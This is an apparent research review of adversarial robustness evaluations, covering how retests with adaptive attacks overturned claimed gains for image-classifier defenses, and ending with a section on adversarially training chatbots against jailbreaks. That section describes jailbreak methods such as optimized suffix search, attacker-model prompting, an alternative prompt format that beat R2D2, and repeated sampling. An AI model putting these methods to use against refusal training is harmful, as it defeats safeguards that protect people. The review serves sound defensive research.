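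The second bilateral network's score had also been a warning sign. Wang and Zhang trained it with a budget of 4/255 but tested it at 8/255, where it scored 66.9% under 20-step PGD. A network trained at 8/255 scored 57.8%. Training on smaller changes should not normally give better protection against larger ones. The 4/255 training budget may also partly explain why the bilateral networks have the lowest corrected figures.

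Wang and Zhang went beyond cross-entropy and attacked the second network with the margin loss (the highest wrong logit minus the true one), which Croce and Hein also compare with DLR. Accuracy was 60.3% after 200 steps and 59.3% after 1,000, so the attack seemed to have converged. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was less than half as high. The margin-loss attack had converged to a poor solution, and running more untargeted steps could not fix that.

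They also concluded that the network had no gradient masking because transfer attacks were weaker than white-box attacks, but that result does not rule out masking. One of their two source networks was undefended, and the other was a second bilateral network, whose gradients were probably misleading too. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, would have been more informative. It left 66.77% accuracy on the second bilateral network, slightly less than Auto-PGD with cross-entropy did. The same was true for feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and the Max-Mahalanobis network. On the 2017 PGD-trained network, Square Attack left accuracy 8 points higher than the gradient attack did.

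The attack's starting point also matters. In tests by Liu and colleagues, PGD with the margin loss and 100 steps per image left adversarial interpolation with 66.72% accuracy. With the same number of steps, an attack that first moves in a random direction chosen to change the network's outputs left 49.35%. Liu and colleagues then learned from successful attacks which output changes made the best starts. With 150 steps per image, those starts left 40.01%, while reversed starts left 55.47%. On a robust network trained with extra unlabeled images, reversing the starts changed accuracy by only 0.2 points.

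### GAIRAT and the images it ignored

Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIRAT) keeps the standard attack and the true labels but changes how much each image counts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, argued that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every altered image. They proposed to spend that capacity on images near the boundary between classes. To estimate an image's distance from the boundary, they count the steps of the training attack that it resists. They call the count κ and turn it into a weight:

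w = ½ [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]

K is the number of attack steps, usually 10, and λ controls how strongly the method favors vulnerable images. With λ = 0, an image that the network misclassifies before any attack gets a weight of almost 1. An image that resists five steps gets 0.5, one that resists seven gets 0.018, and one that resists all ten gets 0.000045. The weights are rescaled to average 1. Training starts with equal weights because the step counts are not very informative while the network is still poor.

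The method was also meant to reduce robust overfitting, in which, late in training, accuracy under attack falls on test images while it keeps improving on training images. On a wide network trained on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT scored 53.76% under 20-step PGD at the end of training, compared with 46.73% for ordinary PGD training. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only 1 point lower. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also ran PGD for up to 100 steps and found that the results had converged.

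In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained the network and ran the same 20-step attack, but multiplied the logits by 10 before computing the loss. They did the same for PGD training and for friendly adversarial training, which stops the training attack soon after it causes a mistake.

| Training method | Logits unchanged | Logits × 10 |
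|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.73% | 52.61% |
| Friendly adversarial training | 46.79% | 68.63% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% |

The logits were scaled by factors from 0.01 to 100. PGD training and friendly adversarial training were least robust with their logits unchanged, while GAIRAT was least robust at a factor of 10. With 40 attack steps and five random starts, GAIRAT's accuracy fell from 50.32% to 43.27%.

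### Why larger logits helped the attack

Hitaj and colleagues suggest that multiplying the logits restores gradients that GAIRAT had suppressed, and they cite Croce and Hein's scaling test. But Croce and Hein restored the gradients by dividing the logits. Multiplying them makes confident predictions more confident, which shrinks the gradient further.

A more likely explanation is that GAIRAT's logits are too close together. Once an image resists most of the attack steps, it has almost no weight in the loss, so training does little to make the network more confident about it. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1, the closest wrong class has 0.8, and the other eight classes have 0. The network gives 21% to the true class, 17% to the closest wrong class and 7.7% to each of the rest. The standard attack follows the cross-entropy gradient, which then puts only 22% of its wrong-class weight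 on the closest wrong class. The rest goes toward raising eight classes that are far from winning.

Multiplying the logits by 10 gives 10, 8 and 0. The closest rival class now has 99.7% of the weight on wrong classes, so the attack concentrates on the nearest boundary. The factor 1 − p_y falls from 0.79 to 0.12, which is still large enough to compute with. In a network where the margin is 2 before scaling, the same multiplication would shrink the factor to 2 in a billion. It therefore helps an attack to scale logits up when they are close together and down when they are far apart.

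This explanation is an inference from the formula, but other attacks support it. The margin loss considers only the strongest wrong class, whatever the scale. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) used it in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* to attack an 18-layer GAIRAT network and measured 45.77% accuracy, compared with 56.29% under ordinary PGD. For a PGD-trained network, accuracy under the two attacks differed by only 1.4 points.

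### The reply and the later methods

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had seen part of the problem. They report in an appendix that an attack by Carlini and Wagner reduced accuracy to around 40% for both GAIRAT and ordinary PGD training. In their conclusion, they concede that GAIRAT resists PGD very well but not every other attack equally well, and that nobody can expect training against one attack to protect against all of them.

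That reply does not fit the evidence well. The attack by Hitaj and colleagues is PGD with the same budget and number of steps, and only the scale of the logits differs. Ordinary PGD training also uses a single attack, yet its robustness carries over to other attacks. Gao and colleagues trained a GAIRAT network with the margin-loss attack, and it still did poorly against that same attack. The weakness seems to come from the weighting itself, not just from a mismatch between training and testing.

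Gao and colleagues, two of whom had worked on GAIRAT, found that about four-fifths of the training images had weights below 0.2. They also compared the 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD with the 10,000 most vulnerable to the margin-loss attack, and found that many images were on only one list. An image that looks safe under PGD can therefore lose nearly all its weight even though another attack still succeeds against it.

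Their alternative, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), makes two altered copies of every image, one with each attack. Each copy has a weight of 2√(1 − V). For the PGD copy, V is the probability the network gives the true class. For the other copy, V is that probability minus the highest probability given to a wrong class. If the network gives the true class a probability of 75% on the PGD copy, that copy has a weight of 1, and at 96% the weight is 0.4. The total weight for an image and its copies cannot fall below a fixed minimum, so no image drops out of training. The results for 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks were as follows.

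| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | Margin-loss attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.88% | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
| GAIRAT | 80.97% | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% |
| LRAT | 82.80% | 53.01% | 50.49% | 48.60% |

GAIRAT scored 5 points higher than PGD training under the PGD attack but 16 points lower under AutoAttack. LRAT avoided that drop but gave no measurable benefit, and it needs two attacks per image. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that its improvement under AutoAttack is minor. Their best version, which gives the minimum weight to PGD examples instead of unaltered images, scored 48.90%, a third of a point above PGD training. On the SVHN dataset of house numbers, LRAT scored 47.65%, PGD training 47.84% and GAIRAT 38.74%.

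Adding the weights to TRADES gave the same pattern. GAIRAT's weights raised accuracy under PGD from 53.26% to 60.90% but lowered it under AutoAttack from 48.15% to 35.29%. With LRAT's weights, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.24%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also built a version that held up under AutoAttack. It starts from robust self-training, a 2019 method that applies the TRADES loss to CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra images. For each image, the new version multiplies the penalty on a PGD example by GAIRAT's weight w, and the penalty on an example from the Carlini and Wagner attack by 1 − w. An image that resists PGD therefore gets more weight on the second penalty instead of being nearly ignored. This network scored 59.64% under AutoAttack, compared with 59.53% for robust self-training without the weights. Liu and colleagues' stronger attack lowered both scores by 0.11 points.

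Another 2020 method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), changes only the weight of a penalty on differences between the network's outputs for an image and its altered copy. The penalty counts more when the network gives the unaltered image's true class a low probability. The classification loss on altered images keeps its full weight, so images the network classifies confidently still contribute to training. Liu and colleagues list a reported accuracy of 65.04% for a MART network trained with extra unlabeled images, but measured 56.20%. The network kept most of its robustness, though it scored 3 points lower than robust self-training, which used the same architecture and extra images.

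## Components added to adversarially trained image classifiers

Feature scattering, GAIRAT and similar variants change how a network trains. Other researchers kept adversarial training and added a component to the network, such as an unusual activation function or a filter that cleans the image before classification. They reported that the component raised robust accuracy. When others retested these systems with attacks designed around the component, nearly all of the gain disappeared, and several systems were less robust than an adversarially trained network without it.

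### Testing the network with and without the component

A robust accuracy of 50% is weak evidence that an added component helps, because adversarial training alone may account for all of it. A more useful test compares the complete system with the same network without the component, using the strongest available attack on each. If the component is used during training, this test requires training a second network in the same way without it.

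AutoAttack is usually enough to test the adversarially trained network alone. The network with the added component often needs an adaptive attack, one designed for that particular defense, because the component may behave randomly or have no useful gradient. If both are tested with only the same standard attack, the component can appear to help just by disrupting that attack. Each measured robust accuracy is also an upper bound on the true value, so a gain of a point or two may mean only that the attack on the network with the component was slightly weaker.

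Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is one of the two main techniques used in adaptive attacks on added components. Athalye and colleagues introduced it in their 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients, and it works on components that have no useful gradient. Suppose a component rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16. Any value between 88 and 104 becomes 96, so a small change within that range has no effect and the gradient is zero. BPDA runs the real component when it computes the network's output, but computes the gradient as if the component left the image unchanged. This gives the attack a direction to follow, which is usually good enough because rounding changes the image so little.

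Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles randomness by averaging the gradient over many random draws before each step. Suppose the average gradient for one pixel is 1, but each draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw gives the correct sign only about 58% of the time. Averaging 40 draws reduces the noise to about 0.8, so the sign is correct about 90% of the time.

### k-winners-take-all activations

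Most image classifiers use an activation function that replaces negative outputs with zero. A 2020 defense by Xiao and colleagues, k-winners-take-all, instead keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. They chose this function to make gradients useless to an attacker.

If a layer has the outputs 3.00, 2.99, 1.20 and 0.50, and k is 1, it passes on (3.00, 0, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the second output to 3.01, the layer passes on (0, 3.01, 0, 0), and every later layer receives a very different input. In the setting with the best reported results, each layer keeps a tenth of its outputs, so switches like this happen throughout the network. As a result, the range of possible images is divided into tiny regions, and the loss jumps from one region to the next. The gradient correctly describes the loss within the attack's current region, but not the jumps.

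Xiao and colleagues reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network that combined k-winners-take-all with adversarial training. Croce and Hein measured 18.50% with AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack, run with 30 restarts, lowered the figure to 7.40%. The case later prompted a warning in the RobustBench benchmark.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen defenses from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and substantially reduced the robustness of every one. One defense was an adversarially trained network with a k-winners-take-all component. An attack designed for that component reduced the network's accuracy from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

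The original evaluation used PGD with 20 to 40 steps and no restarts. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They therefore estimated the average slope of the loss over a wider area, using 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each of 100 steps. Averaging cancels out most of the fluctuations, so the attack can follow the overall trend.

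Xiao and colleagues had also tried transfer attacks from an independently trained copy of the network, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. But two networks with the same design can have very different internal representations. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

Adversarial training alone gives an 18-layer network of this kind more than 40% robust accuracy, so adding k-winners-take-all made the network much less robust. The attack used in training probably failed for the same reason as the attack used in testing. If PGD cannot find harmful changes on the jagged loss surface, the network trains on images that are far from the worst case.

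### Random masks in ME-Net

ME-Net, a 2019 defense by Yang and colleagues, randomly deletes a large share of an image's pixels and then reconstructs the image using matrix estimation, which fills in missing values by assuming that the whole image follows a limited number of patterns. The network trains on these reconstructions, which should make it less sensitive to small details. The adversarially trained version uses PGD to attack the complete system during training, with BPDA approximating gradients through the reconstruction step.

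The defense's original evaluation used the same combination of PGD and BPDA and reported 52.8% robust accuracy for the adversarially trained version. The attack had several restarts, but each step used the gradient from only one random mask, which the network would not use again.

Tramèr and colleagues first reproduced the original attack, which reduced accuracy to about 50%. They then averaged the gradient over 40 masks before each step, and accuracy fell to 32%. Croce and Hein measured 26.3%. The same 18-layer architecture scores over 40% with adversarial training alone, so adding ME-Net lowered accuracy by at least 8 points in Tramèr's measurement and almost 14 in Croce and Hein's. As with k-winners-take-all, the likely cause is that the attack used in training was too weak for the complete system.

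The reconstruction contributed little. On CIFAR-10, one of the two reconstruction methods returned almost the same image it had received, with the gaps still in place. Training on masked images seems to provide a little robustness, but far less than adversarial training does. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on masked images without adversarial training, and removed the masking step at test time, they could not push its accuracy below 10%. A network with ordinary training would normally fall to zero.

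### Blending in other images

Mixup inference, a 2020 method by Pang and colleagues, changes how a trained network classifies an image without retraining it. Its main version randomly picks 15 images that the network assigns to a different class than the input. It blends each with the input, giving the input 60% of the weight, and averages the network's logits for the 15 blends.

Blending shrinks the attacker's perturbation by 40%, from 8 to 4.8 on the 0-to-255 scale. But it also shrinks the differences between the input and other images by 40%, so the smaller perturbation doesn't necessarily make the classifier more robust.

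Pang and colleagues started with a network trained using a form of adversarial training that also interpolates between images. The network alone was 42.5% accurate under attack. With mixup inference, which blends each input with other images before classifying it, accuracy was 63.4% against an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% against one meant to account for it. The second attack ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting perturbations, but the average is unlikely to succeed if each run has failed.

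Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the attack, computing each gradient through the complete procedure with newly chosen images. After 50 steps, accuracy was 43.9%, which reduced the apparent gain from about 15 points to 1.4. They expected more restarts to lower accuracy further. Mixup inference did not damage the network as ME-Net did, probably because it takes no part in the adversarial training. But it added almost no robustness, and it requires 15 passes through the network for each classification.

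### Detectors with an unsuitable attack objective

A component that is easy to differentiate can still appear robust if the attacks used to test it optimize the wrong objective. Asymmetrical adversarial training, a 2020 defense by Yin and colleagues, trains a separate detector for each class. Each detector learns to give high scores to unaltered images of its class and low scores to adversarially altered images of other classes. One version of the system chooses the class with the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low.

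Tramèr and colleagues initially expected this defense to hold because it is simple and nothing in it should mask gradients. But the original attack was designed only to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct class's detector gives a score of 4 and the highest-scoring wrong one gives 2. If the attack raises both by 3, its objective improves from 2 to 5, but the correct class still has the higher score, 7 to 5.

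The revised attack objective first makes a chosen wrong class score highest, then raises that score enough to avoid rejection. The attack tries each wrong class in turn. With the threshold set to reject 5% of unaltered images, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary PGD adversarial training. Doubling the steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point, so the remaining robustness appears to be real.

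The procedure trains the wrong detectors to give low scores to altered images, but never trains the correct detector to keep giving high ones. Tramèr and colleagues also suggested that training all the detectors on adversarial examples might make the system more robust, although they did not test this.

### Defenses that run an optimization for every image

Some newer components solve a small optimization problem each time the network classifies an image. They may adjust the network's internal state, or adjust the image to undo an attack. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) retested nine of these methods in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. Four started from networks with little or no robustness. The other five used adversarially trained networks and gave the following results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

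| Component | Reported | Retested | Network alone | Classification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable layer (Kang) | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Lower confidence (Wu) | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Higher confidence (Alfarra) | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-purifier (Hwang) | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Matching views (Mao) | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |

None of the five components improved on the network alone. Most of the tests used 1,000 images, so a loss of one or two points doesn't prove that a component is harmful, but it makes the gains its developers claimed unlikely.

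The methods of Wu and Alfarra adjust images in opposite directions, yet both appeared to help, which shows how easily a component can seem effective. Wu and colleagues adjust each image to lower the network's confidence, on the theory that a successfully attacked image will lose its wrong label more easily than an unaltered image will lose its correct one. Alfarra and colleagues raise the network's confidence in whatever class it already predicts.

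The component alters the input to raise the network's confidence in its prediction, so it cannot correct a wrong one. If the network calls an altered picture of a dog a cat, the component moves the picture further towards "cat". An adversarial example for the bare network therefore also fools the complete system, apart from rare numerical errors. However, the component makes the network highly confident almost everywhere, so the loss becomes nearly flat, which disrupts attacks that rely on gradients or scores. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted class, and found 66.6% accuracy both with and without the component. Examples computed on the bare network with Auto-PGD reduced the accuracy of both versions to 63.7%.

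In several other cases, the original evaluation failed because AutoAttack returns some images unaltered. Researchers ran AutoAttack on the network without the added component, then tested the complete system on the resulting images. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the network already misclassifies it or if no attack succeeds. When the network alone has 53.9% robust accuracy, more than half of the returned images are therefore unaltered, and classifying them correctly is no evidence of robustness.

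Kang and colleagues' method passes the network's features through a differential equation designed to settle at stable points, so that small disturbances die out. The network scored 53.9% without this added layer. With it, accuracy appeared to rise to 60.9% on images transferred from AutoAttack. When Croce and colleagues transferred the most harmful perturbation for every image, including perturbations that had not fooled the original network, accuracy was 52.2%.

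Of the five components, only AID-purifier kept a sizable gain, and only on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. It trains a second network to recognize adversarial images, then adjusts each input until that network classifies it as clean. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. On SVHN at ε = 12/255 it raised accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, well below the 62.0% measured with a transfer attack. But the underlying network was unusually weak. Croce and colleagues reached more than 40% on SVHN with standard adversarial training and no purifier, so training the network better would have been a simpler solution.

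### A small front end that defeats gradient attacks

Gradient masking can occur without randomness, rounding or an optimization loop. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed an ordinary denoising network in front of an image classifier. They trained only this front end, using PGD examples, for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The front end barely changes the image. It is fully differentiable and has a direct connection from input to output, which normally helps gradients pass through.

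The tests covered single systems and random ensembles, which choose one of three such systems each time they process an image. The results below are for adversarially trained classifiers on 500 CIFAR-10 images. All attacks used a budget of 8/255. The columns for gradient attacks and Square Attack are cumulative.

| Training budget, system | Unaltered | Gradient attacks | Plus Square Attack | Transfer from bare classifier |
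|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, single | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| 2/255, ensemble | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 8/255, single | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |
| 8/255, ensemble | 84.8% | 82.2% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

AutoAttack's gradient attacks barely affected any of these systems. Square Attack revealed much of the weakness in the single systems but not in the ensembles, because it compares the network's scores before and after a change to the image, and random switching between networks makes those comparisons unreliable. The simplest and most effective attack was to create adversarial examples for the bare classifier. These also fool the complete system because the front end leaves the image almost unchanged.

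Boytsov and colleagues built these systems to demonstrate gradient masking, not to propose a defense. Their results show that adding a component to an adversarially trained network can make it appear much more robust than it is. With a training budget of 2/255, a classifier with at most 18.2% robust accuracy appeared to have 90.8%, which is higher than that of any network on RobustBench.

An implausible result under one attack does not always mean the developers' claim was wrong. Atzmon and colleagues' 2019 network also looked far too robust under cross-entropy attacks, but its reported accuracy was only about 3 points above its accuracy under AutoAttack. A claim should be judged against the lowest accuracy that any valid attack produces.

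### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) claimed that their network beat the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training of its own, and that adversarial training improved it further. They took inspiration from human vision, in which the eye constantly moves and sees much of a scene at low resolution. Their network receives each CIFAR image at four resolutions, from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4 pixels, with random noise, small shifts and changes of color.

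The network also makes a separate prediction from each of many internal layers, because an attack on the final layer often leaves earlier layers unaffected. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no single layer can dominate. It then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from all of that class's scores. The final score for each class is its third-highest score across the layers, so an attacker can't fool the network by making only one or two layers extremely confident in the wrong class.

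The strongest version combined three of these systems. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported the following accuracies under the version of AutoAttack for random networks.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| A few epochs of FGSM training | 78.13% | 51.28% |
| Best network on RobustBench at the time | 73.71% | 42.67% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 images. A score of 78.13% means 100 correct images, while a network with 73.71% accuracy would be expected to get about 94 right. The claimed CIFAR-10 record could therefore have been due to chance, even before anyone tried a stronger attack. The CIFAR-100 lead was larger and was measured on 512 images.

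Another argument for the defense was that its gradients looked meaningful. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain gray image and followed the gradient towards "apple", the result looked like an apple to a person. This often happens with adversarially trained networks, while ordinary networks produce noise. But ME-Net's gradients had also been easy to interpret, and its robustness was low.

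In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used the released code to train the version without adversarial training, then strengthened the attack in stages. They used 100 test images and ran each test ten times.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
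| Gradients from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over random draws as well | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' predictions in the attacker's copy lowered accuracy under attack by 21.4 points on CIFAR-10, the largest drop from any single step there. On CIFAR-100 the drop was 12.4 points, slightly less than from switching from AutoAttack to 500-step PGD. Averaging gave a much smoother loss, and the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the complete system. CrossMax had therefore made the network harder to attack directly without removing most of its adversarial examples. AutoAttack did not reveal this because it attacked only the complete system, where its gradient attacks could not optimize the loss effectively.

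The first version of this retest ran several attacks in sequence and mistakenly measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be ten times too large. After Fort found the bug, Zhang and colleagues corrected the results and added a separate program that checks the saved adversarial images against the originals.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release the adversarially trained networks, so nobody outside the original project could test them in the same way. Their true robustness is unknown, but the reported 78.13% is not credible on the available evidence. Without adversarial training, the same components produced most of that accuracy, and it did not hold up under testing. The adversarial training also used FGSM, which takes a single step along the gradient, and CrossMax and the random noise had already made that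 gradient unreliable. ME-Net is an earlier example of how a weak training attack can undermine this kind of combination.

### Components added to the leading networks

Developers of more recent components have tested them against adaptive attacks from the start. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness and Generalization with Dictionary Structure* (2025) describes a component that represents a network's features as combinations of learned patterns and sets small values to zero. Its robustness stayed about the same when a BPDA attack ignored this thresholding in the backward pass. The paper also compares the computed gradients with estimates from tiny changes to the input, and finds that errors do not grow with the depth of the network. This comparison can confirm the slope at one point, but an attack needs a slope that remains useful over a longer distance. A k-winners-take-all network could pass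 the same kind of check, because its slopes are correct on each of its plateaus.

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a component to networks that are already near the top of the RobustBench leaderboard, without further training. The method computes the mean and standard deviation of each internal channel over the training images, then replaces every value close to its channel's mean with the mean itself. For example, if a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and the threshold is a quarter of a standard deviation, every value between 1 and 3 becomes 2. The reasoning is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

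MeanSparse raised the leading CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, while lowering its accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.05 points. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.56% to 62.12%.

Amini and colleagues acknowledge that MeanSparse masks gradients. Its output is constant within the replaced range, so the gradient there is zero. They report that the gain also appears under black-box attacks, and that an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the component reduces the gain only slightly. MeanSparse gives no comparable benefit to networks without adversarial training, which is modest evidence that it does more than mask gradients.

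The MeanSparse paper tries several thresholds and keeps the one that gives the highest robust accuracy with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. If the masking affects the attack used in this search, the search can favor thresholds that weaken the attack over ones that make the network more robust. The gain on CIFAR-10 is only 1.57 points, so even a small effect of this kind would matter. RobustBench still ranks the original network, without MeanSparse, first on CIFAR-10.

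## Adversarial training of language models under later attacks

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer anyway. Since 2024, researchers have used adversarial training against jailbreaks, borrowing both the min–max problem and some of the shortcuts from work on images. The failures have differed in part from those on images. R2D2, one of the first models trained this way, mostly withstood a stronger search of the kind used in its training, but a different kind of prompt defeated it completely.

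### What changes when the input is text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can only swap one token for another, so they can't take a small step along a gradient. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which gives roughly 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. The standard optimization attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a harmful string of about that length to add to a request. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that GCG took 20 minutes per prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model on one data-center GPU. By comparison, PGD training on images needs only eight gradient computations per image.

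Text also has no natural ε, because someone attacking a chatbot may write anything, while an attacker who alters an image must keep the change small. Mazeika and colleagues therefore describe adversarial training for chatbots as restricting what the model may output, not as smoothing its response to small changes. Since attackers may also use unfamiliar kinds of prompts, developers of a chatbot meant to refuse harmful requests cannot limit their claims to one kind of perturbation the way developers of image networks can.

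The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. The measured rate is a lower bound on what the best attack would achieve, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### Training on optimized text

R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, is a 7-billion-parameter model that Mazeika and colleagues released with HarmBench, their benchmark of harmful requests. Its training repeats four steps:

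1. Draw 8 prompts from a pool of 180, each paired with the opening of a harmful answer.
2. Run five GCG steps on each prompt against the current model, to make that opening more likely.
3. Update the weights to make the opening less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. A separate loss on harmless conversations keeps the model useful.
4. Return the altered prompts to the pool, and replace 20% of the pool after every 50 updates.

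Keeping the prompts between updates comes from "free" adversarial training, which reuses image perturbations. Over 500 updates, each slot in the pool gets about 111 attack steps on average, while a full GCG attack takes 500. Even so, training took 16 hours on eight GPUs. In a similar setup in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026), weight updates used less than 3% of the computation and the search for attacks used the rest.

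GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against R2D2, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. R2D2's gains were smaller against attacks unlike GCG. PAIR and TAP, which use a second language model to write the prompts, succeeded on 48% and 61% of requests, respectively.

### Cheaper attacks inside the model

Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the search over tokens. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that can change by any amount. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a change δ to the embeddings of a harmful request and adjusts it over ten steps:

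δᵗ⁺¹ = δᵗ + α · sign(∇ log p(harmful answer | x + δᵗ))

Each token's change has a maximum length ε, which for Mistral 7B was 0.05 of the average embedding's length. The model then trains on the altered embeddings with the loss

−log p(refusal | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(useful answer | harmless request)

The second term can fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely. In early experiments it tended to dominate the loss, and some models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues added a cutoff. Their other method, CAPO, needs no harmless data. It compares the model with its original version and trains toward a fixed gap between the refusal and the harmful answer, so widening the gap further does not improve the loss.

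CAT takes 20 forward and backward passes to create one training example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much computation over a whole training run, but they assumed 2,000 updates for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues describe 500. *MixAT* (2025) lists training times of 128 GPU-hours for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT.

The altered embeddings rarely match real tokens, so any protection against real text has to carry over from training on inputs that nobody could type. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still justifies this substitution on the grounds that it takes less computation. To support the substitution, Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075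 is what a correlation that high would give with only four models, so the evidence is weak, and it covers only one text attack.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the activations that a network's layers compute from the embeddings. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reasoned that these activations represent more abstract features, so training there might remove harmful behavior more thoroughly. They used PGD to push the model toward a harmful answer by altering the activations for the request, but not those for the answer, at four evenly spaced layers at once, with a separate limit for each layer. Their strongest version also attacks the embeddings. On Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, it lowered GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9% and PAIR's from 8.9% to 3.3%, while the model still complied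 with 99.8% of harmless requests.

### Stronger searches and unfamiliar prompts

Later tests of the released models gave the following attack success rates. The tests used different requests and automated judges, so small differences between the rates mean little.

| Model | Attack | Developers' figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | Optimized added text | 5.9% | 0% to 12% |
| R2D2 | PAIR | 48% | 7.5% to 60% |
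| R2D2 | Different prompt format | – | 90% to 100% |
| CAT, Zephyr 7B | GCG | 5% | 5% |
| CAT, Zephyr 7B | PAIR | 10% | 42.5% |
| LAT, Llama 3 8B | GCG | 0.9% | 0% |
| LAT, Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 3.3% | 20% |

R2D2 would most closely parallel the image failures if it collapsed under a stronger version of its training attack. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) came close to testing this. It combined a hand-written prompt with a search over added text of up to 10,000 rounds, starting from strings that had worked on easier requests. The attack succeeded on all 50 requests against Llama 2, which had only ordinary safety training, but on just 12% against R2D2. R2D2's resistance to optimized added text therefore seems real, although its training attack was fairly weak.

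The same researchers noticed that R2D2 had learned to refuse one arrangement of text, a request followed by an optimized string. A different prompt format succeeded on 90% of requests without search and on 100% with search. That format was less effective against Llama 2, so it exploited a weakness particular to R2D2. The weakness came from a gap in what the training covered, not from gradient masking.

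Some evidence also points against masking in CAT. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the embedding changes, the attack drove its loss to zero on every model they tested, so the gradients were still useful to the attack. They also tried CAPO with a single attack step, the setting in which image networks suffer catastrophic overfitting. On Gemma, a small model from Google, GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points, at least as much as with ten steps. However, they tested the one-step model only with GCG and do not report a ten-step embedding attack, which would show whether robustness had collapsed within the training budget.

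Repeated sampling can also strengthen an attack on a language model. Chatbots usually generate words partly at random, but many tests use only the most likely answer. *MixAT* reports results for ten sampled answers per request from an adversarially trained Llama 3. As the randomness increased, the average success rate of the attack barely changed, but the chance that at least one of the ten answers was harmful went up. Random restarts have a similar effect in attacks on images.

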